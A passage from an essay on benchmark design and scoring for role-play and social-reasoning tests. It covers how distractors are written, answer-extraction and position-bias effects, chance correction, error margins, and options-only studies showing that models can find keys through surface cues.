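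To check this, the researchers used a dictionary that rates words for valence (how pleasant they are), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much control they suggest). They compared the average ratings of right and wrong answers using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The switched answers differed from the correct ones by no more than about 0.1, and values below 0.2 count as small. The handwritten wrong answers differed more in valence and dominance, but arousal was about the same in all three groups.

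Each question had four wrong answers, and the builders kept the two that followed least from the correct answer. This reduced the risk of a second correct option. Workers then voted on the finished items. The builders also removed items from the development and test sets that were easy for a style classifier. People scored 87% and 84% on samples from these two sets.

Question-switching can also make wrong answers easy to spot, because an answer to one question may not fit another grammatically. In one item, Kai has used Will's computer to buy something online, and the question is "What will Kai want to do next?" One option is "wanted to save money on shipping". It looks like an answer to a question about Kai's motive, and a reader can reject it because it is in the past tense.

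Other distractors are more useful. In one question, Remy gives a hotel concierge her account so that she can check in, and the model has to choose what she will want to do next. The wrong option "arrive at a hotel" fits the scene, but she has already done it. BERT-large, one of the strongest language models at the time, chose that option.

A few distractors are hard to call wrong. In one item, Sydney has woken up and dressed and is ready to start the day, and the options for what Sydney will want to do next include going to the pool and going to work. Only one of these can be the key, but the context gives no reason to prefer either. Distractors this plausible can lead to disagreements over keys, like those that Mousavi and colleagues found in Social IQa.

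The researchers then tested how much BERT-large depended on each part of the item, using the development set.

| What BERT-large saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context, question and options | 66.0% |
| Question and options | 52.7% |
| Context and options | 52.1% |
| Options only | 45.5% |
| (Chance level) | 33.3% |

Sap and colleagues conclude that the task requires both the context and the question, and the drops in accuracy support this. But the model still scored 12.2 points above chance with the options alone, more than a third of the 32.7-point margin it achieved when it also had the context and question.

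A comparison with Story Cloze has to allow for the different chance levels. One way is to divide the points above chance by the most a model could gain over chance:

> Leak = (options-only accuracy − chance level) / (100% − chance level)

This gives 22.4/50, or 45%, for Story Cloze and 12.2/66.7, or 18%, for Social IQa. BERT-large was much more powerful than the style classifier and had far more training examples, so the smaller leak probably reflects more careful writing. But the tasks also differ in other ways. A direct test would compare Social IQa items that have handwritten distractors with otherwise similar items that have switched ones.

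### Changing part of the key

Another method starts from the key and alters a fact or the tone, as in SocialBench. The options then share a topic and most of their words. But if each distractor changes a different detail, the key is the option that has most in common with the others:

> A. He'll shout, then eat biscuit. Scrub the pot.
>
> B. He'll laugh, then eat biscuit. Scrub the pot.
>
> C. He'll shout, then eat nothing. Scrub the pot.
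>
> D. He'll shout, then eat biscuit. Hide the pot.

"Shout", "biscuit" and "scrub" each appear in three options, but only option A contains all three, so a program could find the correct answer by counting words. Test writers can avoid this by changing the same detail in every wrong answer, as in the SocialBench item about Gatsby's military service.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2020) built *MuTual* from English listening exams for Chinese students. In each of its 8,860 items, a model chooses the next line of a conversation. Annotators turned the exam's right and wrong answers into replies, then altered the right reply to make one more wrong one. In one item, a customer praises a restaurant. The right reply thanks her for the compliment. The added wrong reply, which apologises that she has not had a good time, has the right speaker and topic but the wrong attitude.

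The annotators also copied phrases from the conversation into the wrong answers, so that shared words would not reveal the correct one. This worked. In the correct answers, 9.98% of the words also occurred in the conversation, compared with 10.63% in the wrong answers, and a program that matched words scored 27.9%, close to the chance level of 25%. Yet two versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 43.7% and 47.7% with the whole conversation removed, down from about 70%. Cui and colleagues take this drop as evidence of the dataset's quality, but scores this far above chance also suggest that the answers still contained other cues.

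A program can make the changes too. In *SODAPOP*, An, Li and colleagues (2022) used a language model to replace up to three words in correct answers from Social IQa, then rated 1,000 of the results by hand from 1 to 5. The average ratings were above 3.8 for grammar and fluency but below 1.6 for plausibility, so most of these distractors were too clearly wrong to tempt a person.

To find social biases, they kept the items the same and changed only the character's name. Distractors containing "violent" misled a BERT model about 4% more often when the name was typical of African American women than when it was typical of European American women. For "outgoing", the difference was about the same size in the other direction. These effects are small, but they show that how often a distractor misleads a model can depend on a name in the profile that is irrelevant to the right answer.

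### Borrowing replies from other characters

Instead of writing replies to be wrong, test authors can use replies that would be correct in another case. Question-switching takes them from a different question about the same situation. A role-play test can keep the situation and the question but change the character. In the cook item, B might be the reply of a kindly ship's surgeon, C that of a strict boatswain, and D that of a cabin boy who wants everyone to be happy. Each would be correct if the profile described that character.

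*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 invented characters and 64 situations. Models from three companies drafted replies for each character, and psychology experts chose among the drafts and edited them. For the wrong answers, another model picked three other characters' replies to the same situation, leaving out any that were obviously irrelevant or too similar to the correct one. The test has 673 items.

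In one item, the character is very introverted and polite but distant, and files the same complaint about a local injustice in all four replies. One wrong answer adds an attempt to build a coalition, and the other two add moralising and blame. The correct answer is the concise reply in which the character prepares and acts alone.

The models do not see the characters' personality profiles and have to infer personality from invented memories, such as episodes from school or work. When 16 models were given the situation, the options and the character's occupation but no memories, they scored between 24.5% and 29.1%, where chance is 25%. The best score with memories was 64.9%. The scores without memories are much better evidence against surface cues than a check of length or tone. They are close to chance because the same reply can be correct for one character and wrong for another, so no general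 feature, such as warmth, can identify the correct answer throughout the benchmark.

The distractors were also mostly wrong. Three experts who had not helped build the benchmark answered 176 of the items. All three chose the key in 157, and two did in the other 19. But ten of the 11 characters have an extremely high or low score on one personality trait. If the characters were more alike, their replies would be more similar, and the experts might disagree more often.

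Real people's replies can also serve as wrong answers. In the social media part of *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a user's old posts and picks that user's reply to a new one. The distractors are other users' replies to similar posts. The builders used a measure of text similarity to rank 8,045 items and kept 2,000, preferring those in which the correct reply was much closer to the user's persona than any distractor was. This makes the right answer clearer, but it also favours items that a program could solve by comparing texts.

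In *PersonaEval* (2025), the model has to identify who is speaking, and the wrong answers are the characters whose profiles most resemble the speaker's. This makes them more tempting, but also increases the risk that the dialogue won't be enough to tell which character is speaking.

### Distractors written by language models

Many benchmark builders now use models to write the wrong answers because it is quick. The greatest risk is mixing a human-written correct answer with model-written wrong ones. A model that can recognise machine prose can then find the correct answer without knowing anything about the character. If it spots the human-written answer in 60% of four-option items and guesses at random in the rest, it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%.

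SocialBench has this weakness wherever a group item combines a novelist's line with distractors written by GPT-4-Turbo. The part of *TwinVoice* based on eight novels has it too, because the correct answer is the character's original line and a model wrote the distractors. Models had their highest average scores on this part, perhaps because they recognised human prose or already knew the novels. For the part based on private conversations, Du and colleagues describe the distractors as real messages in one place and as written by GPT-5 in another, so it is unclear whether the same risk applies.

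HellaSwag is an older example of the mixture. Its keys come from video captions and how-to articles, and its distractors from the first GPT model. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine all 10,042 validation items and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. Gemini found language errors in 24.1% of the keys and 68.6% of the sets of distractors, and utterly implausible wording in the distractors of 85.1% of the items. One distractor recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats.

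The gap between 24.1% and 68.6% arises partly because each set contains three distractors. If each distractor were as likely as a key to contain an error (24.1%), and errors were independent, about 56% of the sets (1 − 0.759³) would contain at least one. The implausible wording is the more serious problem, and it helps explain why models do well on HellaSwag even without the opening text.

Current models rarely write such nonsense, but their distractors still have a recognisable style. For *SUREON*, a benchmark about videos of surgery, Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) had models write questions, keys and distractors from surgeons' spoken commentary. The keys and distractors differed in length, specificity, clinical detail and phrasing. Distractors from a single model also shared patterns of grammar and vocabulary. The keys and distractors again had the same author, but the keys restated what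 a surgeon had said, while the distractors were invented.

In Xu and colleagues' LIFECHOICE, the correct answer could also be more specific than the distractors. GPT-4 wrote all the options, which removes the contrast between a novelist's prose and a model's, but it could base the correct answer on the character's real decision and had to make up the distractors.

Perez and colleagues tried to remove the differences by showing the models correct answers from other questions as examples of style. They also had three models write distractors and drew at random from the combined pool. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports using examples. When its prompts included similar questions with their distractors, and the model gave a reason for each new distractor, the new distractors were closer to those human authors had written.

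Using a newer or larger model does not reliably remove the cues. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) had five models write distractors for science exam questions. The models' distractors resembled one another more than they resembled the human-written ones. The researchers then tried always choosing the option whose subject is most prominent in Wikipedia, without reading the question.

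On SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, this shortcut found the key 34.0% of the time with human-written distractors and 39.0% with distractors from Qwen3-80B. With distractors from GPT-OSS-120B, it found the key 19.4% of the time, below the chance level of 25%. The questions and keys were the same, so whether the shortcut beat chance depended on who or what wrote the distractors. SciQ tests facts, and the numbers would probably differ for social replies, but a model's habits could affect the kindness or formality of its distractors in the same way.

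A wrong answer that a model rates as likely may not tempt people. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to wrong answers with how often students chose them, and found only moderate correlations. Small models matched the students' choices about as well as large ones. Test writers who want wrong answers that reflect human misunderstandings therefore still need to try them on people.

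Models can also misclassify the options they write. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models*, cite this as a continuing problem when ChatGPT writes items whose options represent traits. The equivalent mistake in a role-play item is a distractor that is supposed to be out of character but that the character might well say.

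### Filtering out items that a program can solve

In the last method, test builders run a classifier on the finished items with the scenarios removed, then discard the items it solves or give them new distractors. This can catch cues that the item writers missed, but only if the classifier is good at finding them.

*SciCustom* (2026), a science benchmark with model-written distractors, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the options and a simplified question without the supporting context. The model scored 22%, close to random guessing. This suggests that the options don't give away the answer, but the model had not been trained on similar items. Perez and colleagues point out that a model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can exploit cues that an untrained one misses. They therefore filtered their items with both trained and untrained models, which reduced the training set from 176,600 items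 to about 76,000. For the final test, they also replaced distractors until a stronger trained model answered incorrectly.

Even after this, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 31.8% of the test questions correctly without the video, and GPT-5.1 answered 25.8%, compared with 14.6% expected by chance. Both models saw the questions as well as the options, so some of this accuracy may come from medical knowledge rather than clues in the wording.

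Filtering can also raise the share of items with a wrong key. A classifier is less likely to pick the keyed answer when the key is wrong, so faulty items tend to stay in the benchmark. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items have a wrong key, and the classifier picks the keyed answer in half of the sound items but only a fifth of the faulty ones. Removing those items leaves 450 sound items and 80 faulty ones, so the share of faulty items rises from 10% to 15%.

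Choosing distractors because they fool a program has a similar effect, since a second correct answer can also fool it. HellaSwag used distractors chosen this way, and people reviewed the items afterwards, but Chizhov and colleagues still found more than one correct option in 8.0% of the items.

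## How choices become scores

Even with a sound answer key and good distractors, the same model can get different scores depending on how testers record its choice. Testers usually record the letter the model writes, the probability it gives each letter, or the probability it gives each full reply. They can use probabilities because a language model assigns one to every possible next token.

### A letter the model writes

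Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) ask models to put a letter inside a marked answer field in *INCLUDE-2.0*, a test of regional knowledge in 91 languages. They chose this method partly because several companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. They concede that the scores depend on the ability to follow instructions as well as on knowledge.

A program then has to find the letter in the model's response, and a strict program can miss correct answers. In early trials of the medical tests in *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) saw models lose credit for right answers in the wrong format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. Their final program accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both.

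The rule used to extract an answer from a model's reply can affect the score more than the choice of model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37% from three such rules applied to the same Qwen3-8B replies. Those were maths problems with numerical answers, and the spread is probably smaller when the answers are letters. But a loose rule can still mistake the article "A" for a choice.

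Testers also disagree about replies that contain no letter. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 items correctly and 20 incorrectly, and names no option in the other 20. It scores 60% if the missing answers count as wrong and 75% if the tester leaves them out. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong, on the grounds that they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports them separately and excludes them when calculating how often misleading hints sway a model. Leaving them out favours a model that fails to answer the hard items. If testers publish the number of missing answers, readers can work out both scores.

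### Replies in character

Models are more likely to leave out the answer letter when role-playing, because they have to talk like the character in their profile, for example a ship's cook, and also give a letter such as "A". A model that only speaks as the cook gets no credit.

In *INCHARACTER*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) gave personality questionnaires to models playing 32 well-known characters. Some models were reluctant or unable to pick an option, so the researchers had a second model extract the choice. They also asked open questions and had a model convert each reply to a score on a five-point scale. In a check of 100 conversions against human judgement, GPT-4 scored 71%, with half credit for being one point off. It scored 82% when the scale used descriptive labels such as "introverted" instead of "disagree".

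Newer models would probably convert replies to letters more accurately, but some replies don't fit a single letter. In the cook item, for example, "He'll roar, but it passes" falls between A and B. A tester can avoid most of these cases by letting the model speak as the cook first and then asking it for a letter on a separate line.

### The probability of each letter

A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can skip the written reply, compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token, and record the most probable letter. This always produces an answer, but it may not be the one the model would go on to give. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is "A" although the model chooses C. If the model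 was going to start with "I believe", all four letters may have tiny probabilities, and the differences between them mean little.

In *My Answer is C* (2024), the first-token choice and the written answer disagreed in more than 60% of cases for some models of that time. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the scoring method changed which of two models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gemma-7B scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while Llama-2-7B scored 34.9% and 43.1%. First-token scoring seems a poor fit for role-play because a model speaking as the cook is even less likely to start its answer with a letter.

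### The probability of each full reply

In the third method, the program takes the scene up to the sailor's question and calculates how likely the model would be to continue with the text of each of the four replies, rather than with a letter. This comes closer to measuring what the model would say as the cook, but the result depends on the length and wording of the replies.

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the reply gets longer. Suppose one reply has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has eight with 0.6 each. The products are 0.5⁴ = 6.3% and 0.6⁸ = 1.7%, so the short reply scores higher. If the tester averages over tokens to correct for length, the long reply scores higher. Romanou and colleagues cite such effects as another reason to prefer written letters. Common phrases also have an advantage over rare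 ones, so a bland reply could score higher than a line of sailor's slang that suits the cook better.

### Preference for positions and labels

A model may also favour an option because of its place in the list or the letter beside it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this by running MMLU four times, with every correct answer at A in the first run, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth. A model with no preference would score the same each time. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scores, in percentage points. "Reasoning first" means the model was prompted to think step by step.

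| Model | English, immediate answer | English, reasoning first | Chinese, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

The preference is usually weaker in larger models and when models write out their reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost none in its built-in thinking mode. However, GPT-5.2 was steady in English but varied by 20.8 points in Chinese. A tester who checks only the English half of a benchmark like SocialBench could miss that variation.

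Some variation between runs comes from randomness in how models choose words. Warner and colleagues used a small medical test to separate this randomness from the effect of option order. Grok 4's scores varied by 11 points when they shuffled the options between runs and by 2 points when they kept the order fixed. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 5 and 3 points.

An option's position affects a model's choice most when the model has little else to base it on. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the answer options from a Ukrainian exam for judges without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45% of the time and the first less than 8%. Its accuracy was 12% when the correct answer came first and 65% when it came last. Changing the option labels from Latin letters to Cyrillic ones or digits hardly changed how often it picked the first option,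 but how often it picked the last varied between 31% and 48%. In role-play items, two replies often seem about equally good, so the same preference for later options could determine the model's answer to many items.

Examples in the prompt can also create a preference for one answer position. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, gave each question four random options, and put five solved examples before it. When they moved the "correct" answers to one position, they also moved them there in the examples. Guessing would give 25% accuracy, but all 13 models averaged at least 40%, and some exceeded 95% by copying the pattern in the examples.

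A model's preference for certain answer positions raises its score if the correct answers happen to be in those positions more often. This is a particular risk when a model writes the items. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), nearly all the models tested put the correct answer at D too rarely. If only 10% of the correct answers are at D, a model that never picks D and guesses evenly among the other three letters scores 30%, not 25%.

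### Shuffling, averaging and requiring every answer to be right

The easiest way to reduce the effect of a model's tendency to favour certain answer positions is to shuffle each item's options once. The correct answers then no longer follow a pattern that this tendency could match, although luck still affects which of them land in a favoured position.

A more thorough remedy is to ask each item once per rotation. With four options, each rotation moves every reply one place along and the last reply to the front, so the key appears once in each position. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks position j with probability qⱼ. Its average accuracy over the rotations is:

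> (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄)/4 = 1/4

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the result is exactly chance level, however strong the preference. The tester can then average the results or give credit only if the model is right in every rotation. Five imaginary models show the difference:

| Model | Average over four rotations | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks position A | 25% | 0% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% | 0.4% |
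| Knows 60% of items, picks A on the rest | 70% | 60% |
| Has a 90% chance of being right each time | 90% | 66% |
| Finds every key by a surface cue | 100% | 100% |

Requiring four right answers removes nearly all the credit for guessing. It also sharply lowers the score of a model that slips occasionally, as the fourth model shows, so it measures consistency as well as skill. The average is better for estimating how often a model picks the right reply, and the stricter score is better for measuring how many of its choices are stable. Neither score detects a model that always prefers the same kind of content, such as the kindest reply, because the model picks that reply wherever it appears among the options.

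Testers can also ask each question with its answer options in several orders and take the most common answer. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions. Voting across three orders raised accuracy on a separate set from 85.4% to 90.2%, but this came from only two changed answers. The resulting score is for a system that answers each question three times, which may do better than the same model answering once.

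Nowak and colleagues removed the letters instead. They put a dash before every option, had the model write out its chosen answer in full, and used a small language model to match that answer to the option closest in meaning. The variance in accuracy between option orders fell to about a third of its previous level, with little loss of accuracy. In role-play tests, this method also lets the model answer with a line of dialogue. The matching could go wrong if the tested model paraphrases and the options differ by only a word or two.

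### Correcting for chance

Scores on items with different numbers of options are not directly comparable, because guessing earns more when there are fewer. To correct for this, testers can use the guessing equation from cultural consensus theory, with s as the share of items the model knows and k as the number of options:

> accuracy = s + (1 − s)/k

Subtracting 1/k from both sides gives accuracy − 1/k = s × (1 − 1/k). Solving for s gives the same formula as the leak measure for Story Cloze and Social IQa:

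> s = (accuracy − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

An accuracy of 60% then means something different for each number of options:

| Options | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.10/0.50 = 20% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0.267/0.667 = 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.35/0.75 = about 47% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.475/0.875 = about 54% |

SocialBench averages four-option and eight-option categories without this correction, so equal scores in two categories need not represent equal skill.

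The corrected score equals the share of items the model knows only if the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that can always rule out two of four options but has to guess between the other two scores 50% on average. The correction turns this into 33%, although the model is never sure of an answer. The formula also assumes that every response names an option. If a fifth of the responses do not, and the tester counts them as wrong, a random guesser scores 20% on four-option items, and the corrected score is negative.

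### Splitting an item into true/false statements

True/false statements, as in CulturalBench's harder form, also reduce the reward for guessing. But the 6.25% chance level for getting all four right applies only to a model that guesses true or false with equal probability for each. A model that uses the fact that exactly one statement is true can mark one at random as true and the rest as false, which gives it a 25% chance. A model that guesses separately for each statement can raise its chance to about 10.5% (0.25 × 0.75³) by answering "true" only a quarter of the time.

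Splitting an item into separate true/false statements also changes the task, because the model has to decide whether each reply is good enough, not just which is best. Suppose a model rates the cook's possible replies at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for how well they suit him, and calls anything above 0.5 true. It picks the right reply from the list, but fails the true/false version because it also accepts the reply rated 0.6. It ranks the replies in the same order both times, so its lower score is not by itself evidence of missing knowledge.

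The same problem affects comparisons with people. Chiu and colleagues report human accuracy of 92.4% on both forms of CulturalBench, but their annotators saw all four options together, whereas the models judged one statement at a time. People might also score lower if they had to judge each statement alone.

### Error margins

A benchmark contains only some of the items its builders could have written, and another selection would give a somewhat different score. If the items are independent and each has one correct answer, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy p on N items is approximately:

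> margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/N)

For a score of 56% on 193 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44/193) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points, so the plausible range is 49% to 63%. The score and item count match GPT-4-Turbo's 2024 result on SocialBench's situational items, but the formula is only a rough guide there because those items give partial credit. Halving the margin would take four times as many items.

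When two models answer the same items, the tester can compare them more precisely by looking at the items on which they differ. Suppose both models are right or both wrong on 151 of the 193 items, only the first is right on 30, and only the second on 12. The first model leads by 18 items, or 9.3 points. If the tester treats the scores as coming from separate sets of items, the margin of error for the difference is 9.7 points, so the lead could be chance. Using the paired answers reduces the margin to about 6.4 points, which is smaller than the lead.

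Repeating a test with the same items does not reveal the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. El Boudouri and colleagues cite the small spread between their runs as evidence that the differences between models are unlikely to be random, but those runs all used the same items. On the 241 items about staying in character, the choice of items alone gives Gemini-1.5-Pro's score a margin of error of about 6 points. Its 54-point gap with GPT-4o in that category is still far too large to be due to chance.

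Items that share a character or template make the margin wider. If a model misunderstands the cook, it may fail every item about him, so ten items about one cook provide less information than ten items about ten people. With m items per character, the margin grows by a factor of about:

> √(1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between results on items about the same character. If r is 0.1 and each character has ten items, the factor is √1.9, or 1.38, and the 7-point margin becomes almost 10 points. SocialBench has about 66 style items per character, so even a correlation of 0.05 would double the margin. Nobody has published the actual correlation, but anyone with the item results could estimate it.

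Items made from the same template are also not independent. The test comparing Ghana and the United States has 525 items, but they are three versions of 175 questions. Moving the key to a different position doesn't add independent items either, so Ovcharov calculates his margins of error from 400 items, not from the 1,600 answers he collected this way. Romanou and colleagues warn that treating related results as independent makes the margins too narrow. A tester can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole characters at random, with all their items, and measuring how much the recalculated score varies.

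## How models find the answer without the scenario

A narrow margin of error is of little use if a model can find the correct answer without reading about the character. Researchers check for this with an options-only test, in which they show the model the answer options without the profile, situation or question and ask it to choose. If its accuracy is well above chance, something in the options points to the correct answer. Most of this research uses general tests of science, common sense or academic knowledge, so applying the findings to role-play takes some inference.

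### Seven routes to the key

The original cook item gave little away, because its replies were about equally long and most of them had some appeal. This version has the same profile and situation but is badly written on purpose:

> Question: Which reply would the cook give?
>
> A. "Yes. The captain has a temper about food, and you left his soup in the sun. He'll shout. Scrub the pot."
>
> B. "Oh, don't fret, dear boy! He never gets angry."
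>
> C. "There, there! Nobody could be angry with you."
>
> D. "Poor lad! I promise he'll never mind."

The key is A, and a model could find it in at least six ways without using the profile.

| Route | How it leads to A | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A has 21 words and the others have seven to nine | Options |
| Tone and politeness | Only A has no endearment or exclamation mark | Options |
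| Hedging or negation | B, C and D make sweeping denials ("never", "nobody") | Options |
| Words shared with the scenario | A repeats "captain", "temper", "food", "left", "soup" and "sun" | Options and situation |
| One option unlike the rest | Only A predicts that the captain will be angry | Options |
| Guessing the missing question | Only a blunt character would leave a single correct reply | Options |
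| Recalling the source text | Does not work, because the cook is invented | Memory of a book and a clue to which one |

Guessing the missing question takes the most reasoning. Replies B, C and D soothe the sailor, and A does not. If the character were kind, B, C and D would all be correct, but the item should have only one correct answer. A model can therefore infer, without seeing the profile, that the character is probably blunt, which makes A the answer.

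An options-only test can't detect every shortcut. When the situation is removed, a model can't use the fact that option A repeats six words from it. A model can therefore score at chance on the options-only test and still gain points on the full benchmark by matching words in the options to words in the situation.

Answer length is the easiest cue to control, and tone is harder to keep even across the options. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) found in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* that always choosing the longest answer did about as well as guessing on four benchmarks.

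### Loaded wording in a role-play test

In *ACTOR*, Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026) built 17,560 role-play items from 143 literary works. The model being tested reads a character's profile, some earlier behaviour and the current scene, then picks what the character does next from four options. The correct answer is what the character does in the book. A language model wrote the wrong options, which are supposed to be plausible in the scene but out of character, and then revised them to match the correct answer's length and form.

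In one published item, a young law student who will inherit a baronet's title is introduced to the baronet's eldest daughter. The options are that he:

- behaves agreeably during the introduction;
- regards her with "open disdain" throughout;
- "defers slavishly" to the baronet's guidance;
- presses her hand with "ardent presumption".

The first option is correct. It is the shortest, the only one without a word of strong disapproval, and the only one that mentions no other character. According to the profile, the young man has shown no stable temperament so far, and his only recorded behaviour, receiving the baronet's advances "without warmth", if anything favours disdain. The correct answer is therefore easier to find from the wording of the options than from the character.

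Another item has the same weakness. A chambermaid has to answer a man who is questioning her about someone's visits, and her profile gives only her occupation. In the distractors she speaks "greedily", "haughtily" or "eagerly", while in the correct answer she promises, "Certainly not." A model could get this right by rejecting every option that uses an adverb to describe how she speaks. Qwen-2.5-7B, however, chose the eager reply.

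Models did well on the benchmark even without training on the task, with Qwen-3-32B scoring 78.3%. Gao and colleagues then trained three models on pairs of real and invented behaviour from 115 of the books. Accuracy rose by about nine points overall and by seven to nine points on the 28 books left out of training. They take this as a sign that the models learned something general about inferring behaviour from character. Removing the profile lowered the trained models' scores, which gives that reading some support. But the same process produced the invented behaviour for the unseen books, so a model that had learned to recognise it by its wording would improve there too. An options-only test of the trained models would help to separate these explanations, but Gao and colleagues don't report one.

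### Recall of the source text

When an item comes from a published book, a model may have memorized what happens next. To limit this, Gao and colleagues replaced the characters' names with numbers and withheld the titles. When they put both back, every model scored higher. The trained models gained 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the untrained ones gained more.

The models probably remember more than these gains show, because a famous scene can be recognised without its names. The law student is Mr Elliot in Jane Austen's *Persuasion*. The item still sets his meeting with the daughter during a spring excursion to London and uses Austen's phrase "in her first bloom" to describe her. Austen then writes that she found him extremely agreeable. A model that remembers the passage can choose the agreeable option without judging anyone's character.

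Another item is plainly from *A Christmas Carol*. A man who used to be cold and hated Christmas has reformed, and his clerk arrives late for work. In the book, he raises the clerk's salary. Many readers would know this even without the characters' names, but Qwen-2.5-7B had him punish the clerk. The item could be answered by recalling the book, but the model either did not recall the scene or did not use it.

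The higher scores with names also have more than one possible explanation. A name can help a model recall the exact next event or what the character is like. Knowing what a character is like is useful in an application where people talk to famous characters, but it doesn't help with a newly invented character, for whom the model has only the profile.

### Options-only tests of language models

In most earlier options-only studies, including those of Story Cloze and Social IQa, researchers first trained a program on the benchmark. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) carried out the first systematic options-only study of prompted language models, which see a few solved examples but get no further training. They tested LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on three benchmarks that don't involve role-play: ARC (school science questions), MMLU (questions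 on many academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a short text continues).

Each prompt contained five to 25 examples, each consisting of four options and the letter of the correct one. The model then picked a letter for a new set of options. Balepur and colleagues compared the results with a majority baseline, which always gives the letter that is most often correct. The model did significantly better than this baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

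The highest score was LLaMA-2's 0.585 on HellaSwag, 0.33 above the baseline. Of the three benchmarks, only HellaSwag combined human-written correct answers with machine-written wrong ones, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised the difference in style.

Li, Kuncoro and colleagues had already done something similar with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. They calculated the probability Gopher assigned to each answer without the question and took the most probable one. They scored each option separately, so Gopher could not compare them. The last column uses the leak measure from the discussion of Story Cloze, the share of the possible improvement over chance that a model achieves from the answers alone.

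| Benchmark | Chance level | Answers only | With the question | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 43% |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 46% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 4% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 2% |

On Social IQa, the closest of these to a role-play test, BERT-large scored 45.5% from the options alone after training on Social IQa items. Gopher's results make the test look almost free of cues, but Gopher, though much larger, had no such training.

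Larger models also got better at picking the right answer without seeing the question. On HellaSwag, answers-only accuracy rose from 25.8% for a model with 44 million parameters to 57.0% for Gopher. Part of a larger model's improvement may therefore have nothing to do with understanding the question, although accuracy with the question rose faster.

### Three possible explanations

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for their results. The first was that the models had memorised the benchmark's answers during training. The researchers gave the models each question with four copies of the correct answer, with four blank options, or with no options at all. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy rose above the majority baseline only once, and barely.

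This is good evidence that models have not memorised the answer letters. It is weaker evidence that they have not memorised the wording, because recognising the right answer would not help a model choose between four identical copies of it. Memorised wording is the greater risk in role-play tests. A model that has memorised Gatsby's lines would fail the test with four copies but would still pick the real line over three imitations.

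The second explanation was that some options are attractive in themselves. The models judged each option separately, without the question, and called it true or false. To compare this with choosing from a list, Balepur and colleagues converted the judgements into scores:

- 0.25 if the model called no option true, as if it had to guess;
- 0 if it called some options true but not the key;
- 1/n if it called n options true and the key was one of them.

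A model that accepts both the key and one distractor scores 0.5. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse when they judged options one at a time than when they saw the whole list. The appeal of individual options therefore can't fully explain their success on these tests, and they must also have used comparisons between options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better when judging options one at a time, which suggests that each key stood out on its own.

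The rewritten cook item contains both kinds of cue. The sweeping promise in D might make a reader suspicious even if D were the only reply shown. But a reader has to see the other replies to know that A is the longest, or the only discouraging one.

The third explanation was that the models guessed the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. As a control, the model answered a random question from the same benchmark. Models were more accurate with their own question than with the random one in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions contained useful information. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was close to that of the ordinary options-only test.

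Balepur and colleagues then examined by hand the questions LLaMA-2 had generated on ARC. In a sample of 50 cases where the model chose the correct answer, 43 of the generated questions had an answer among the options, and 42% of those 43, or about 18, had the same meaning as the original question. LLaMA-2 could sometimes reconstruct the question, but most of its correct answers must have had another cause.

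### What reasoning models write

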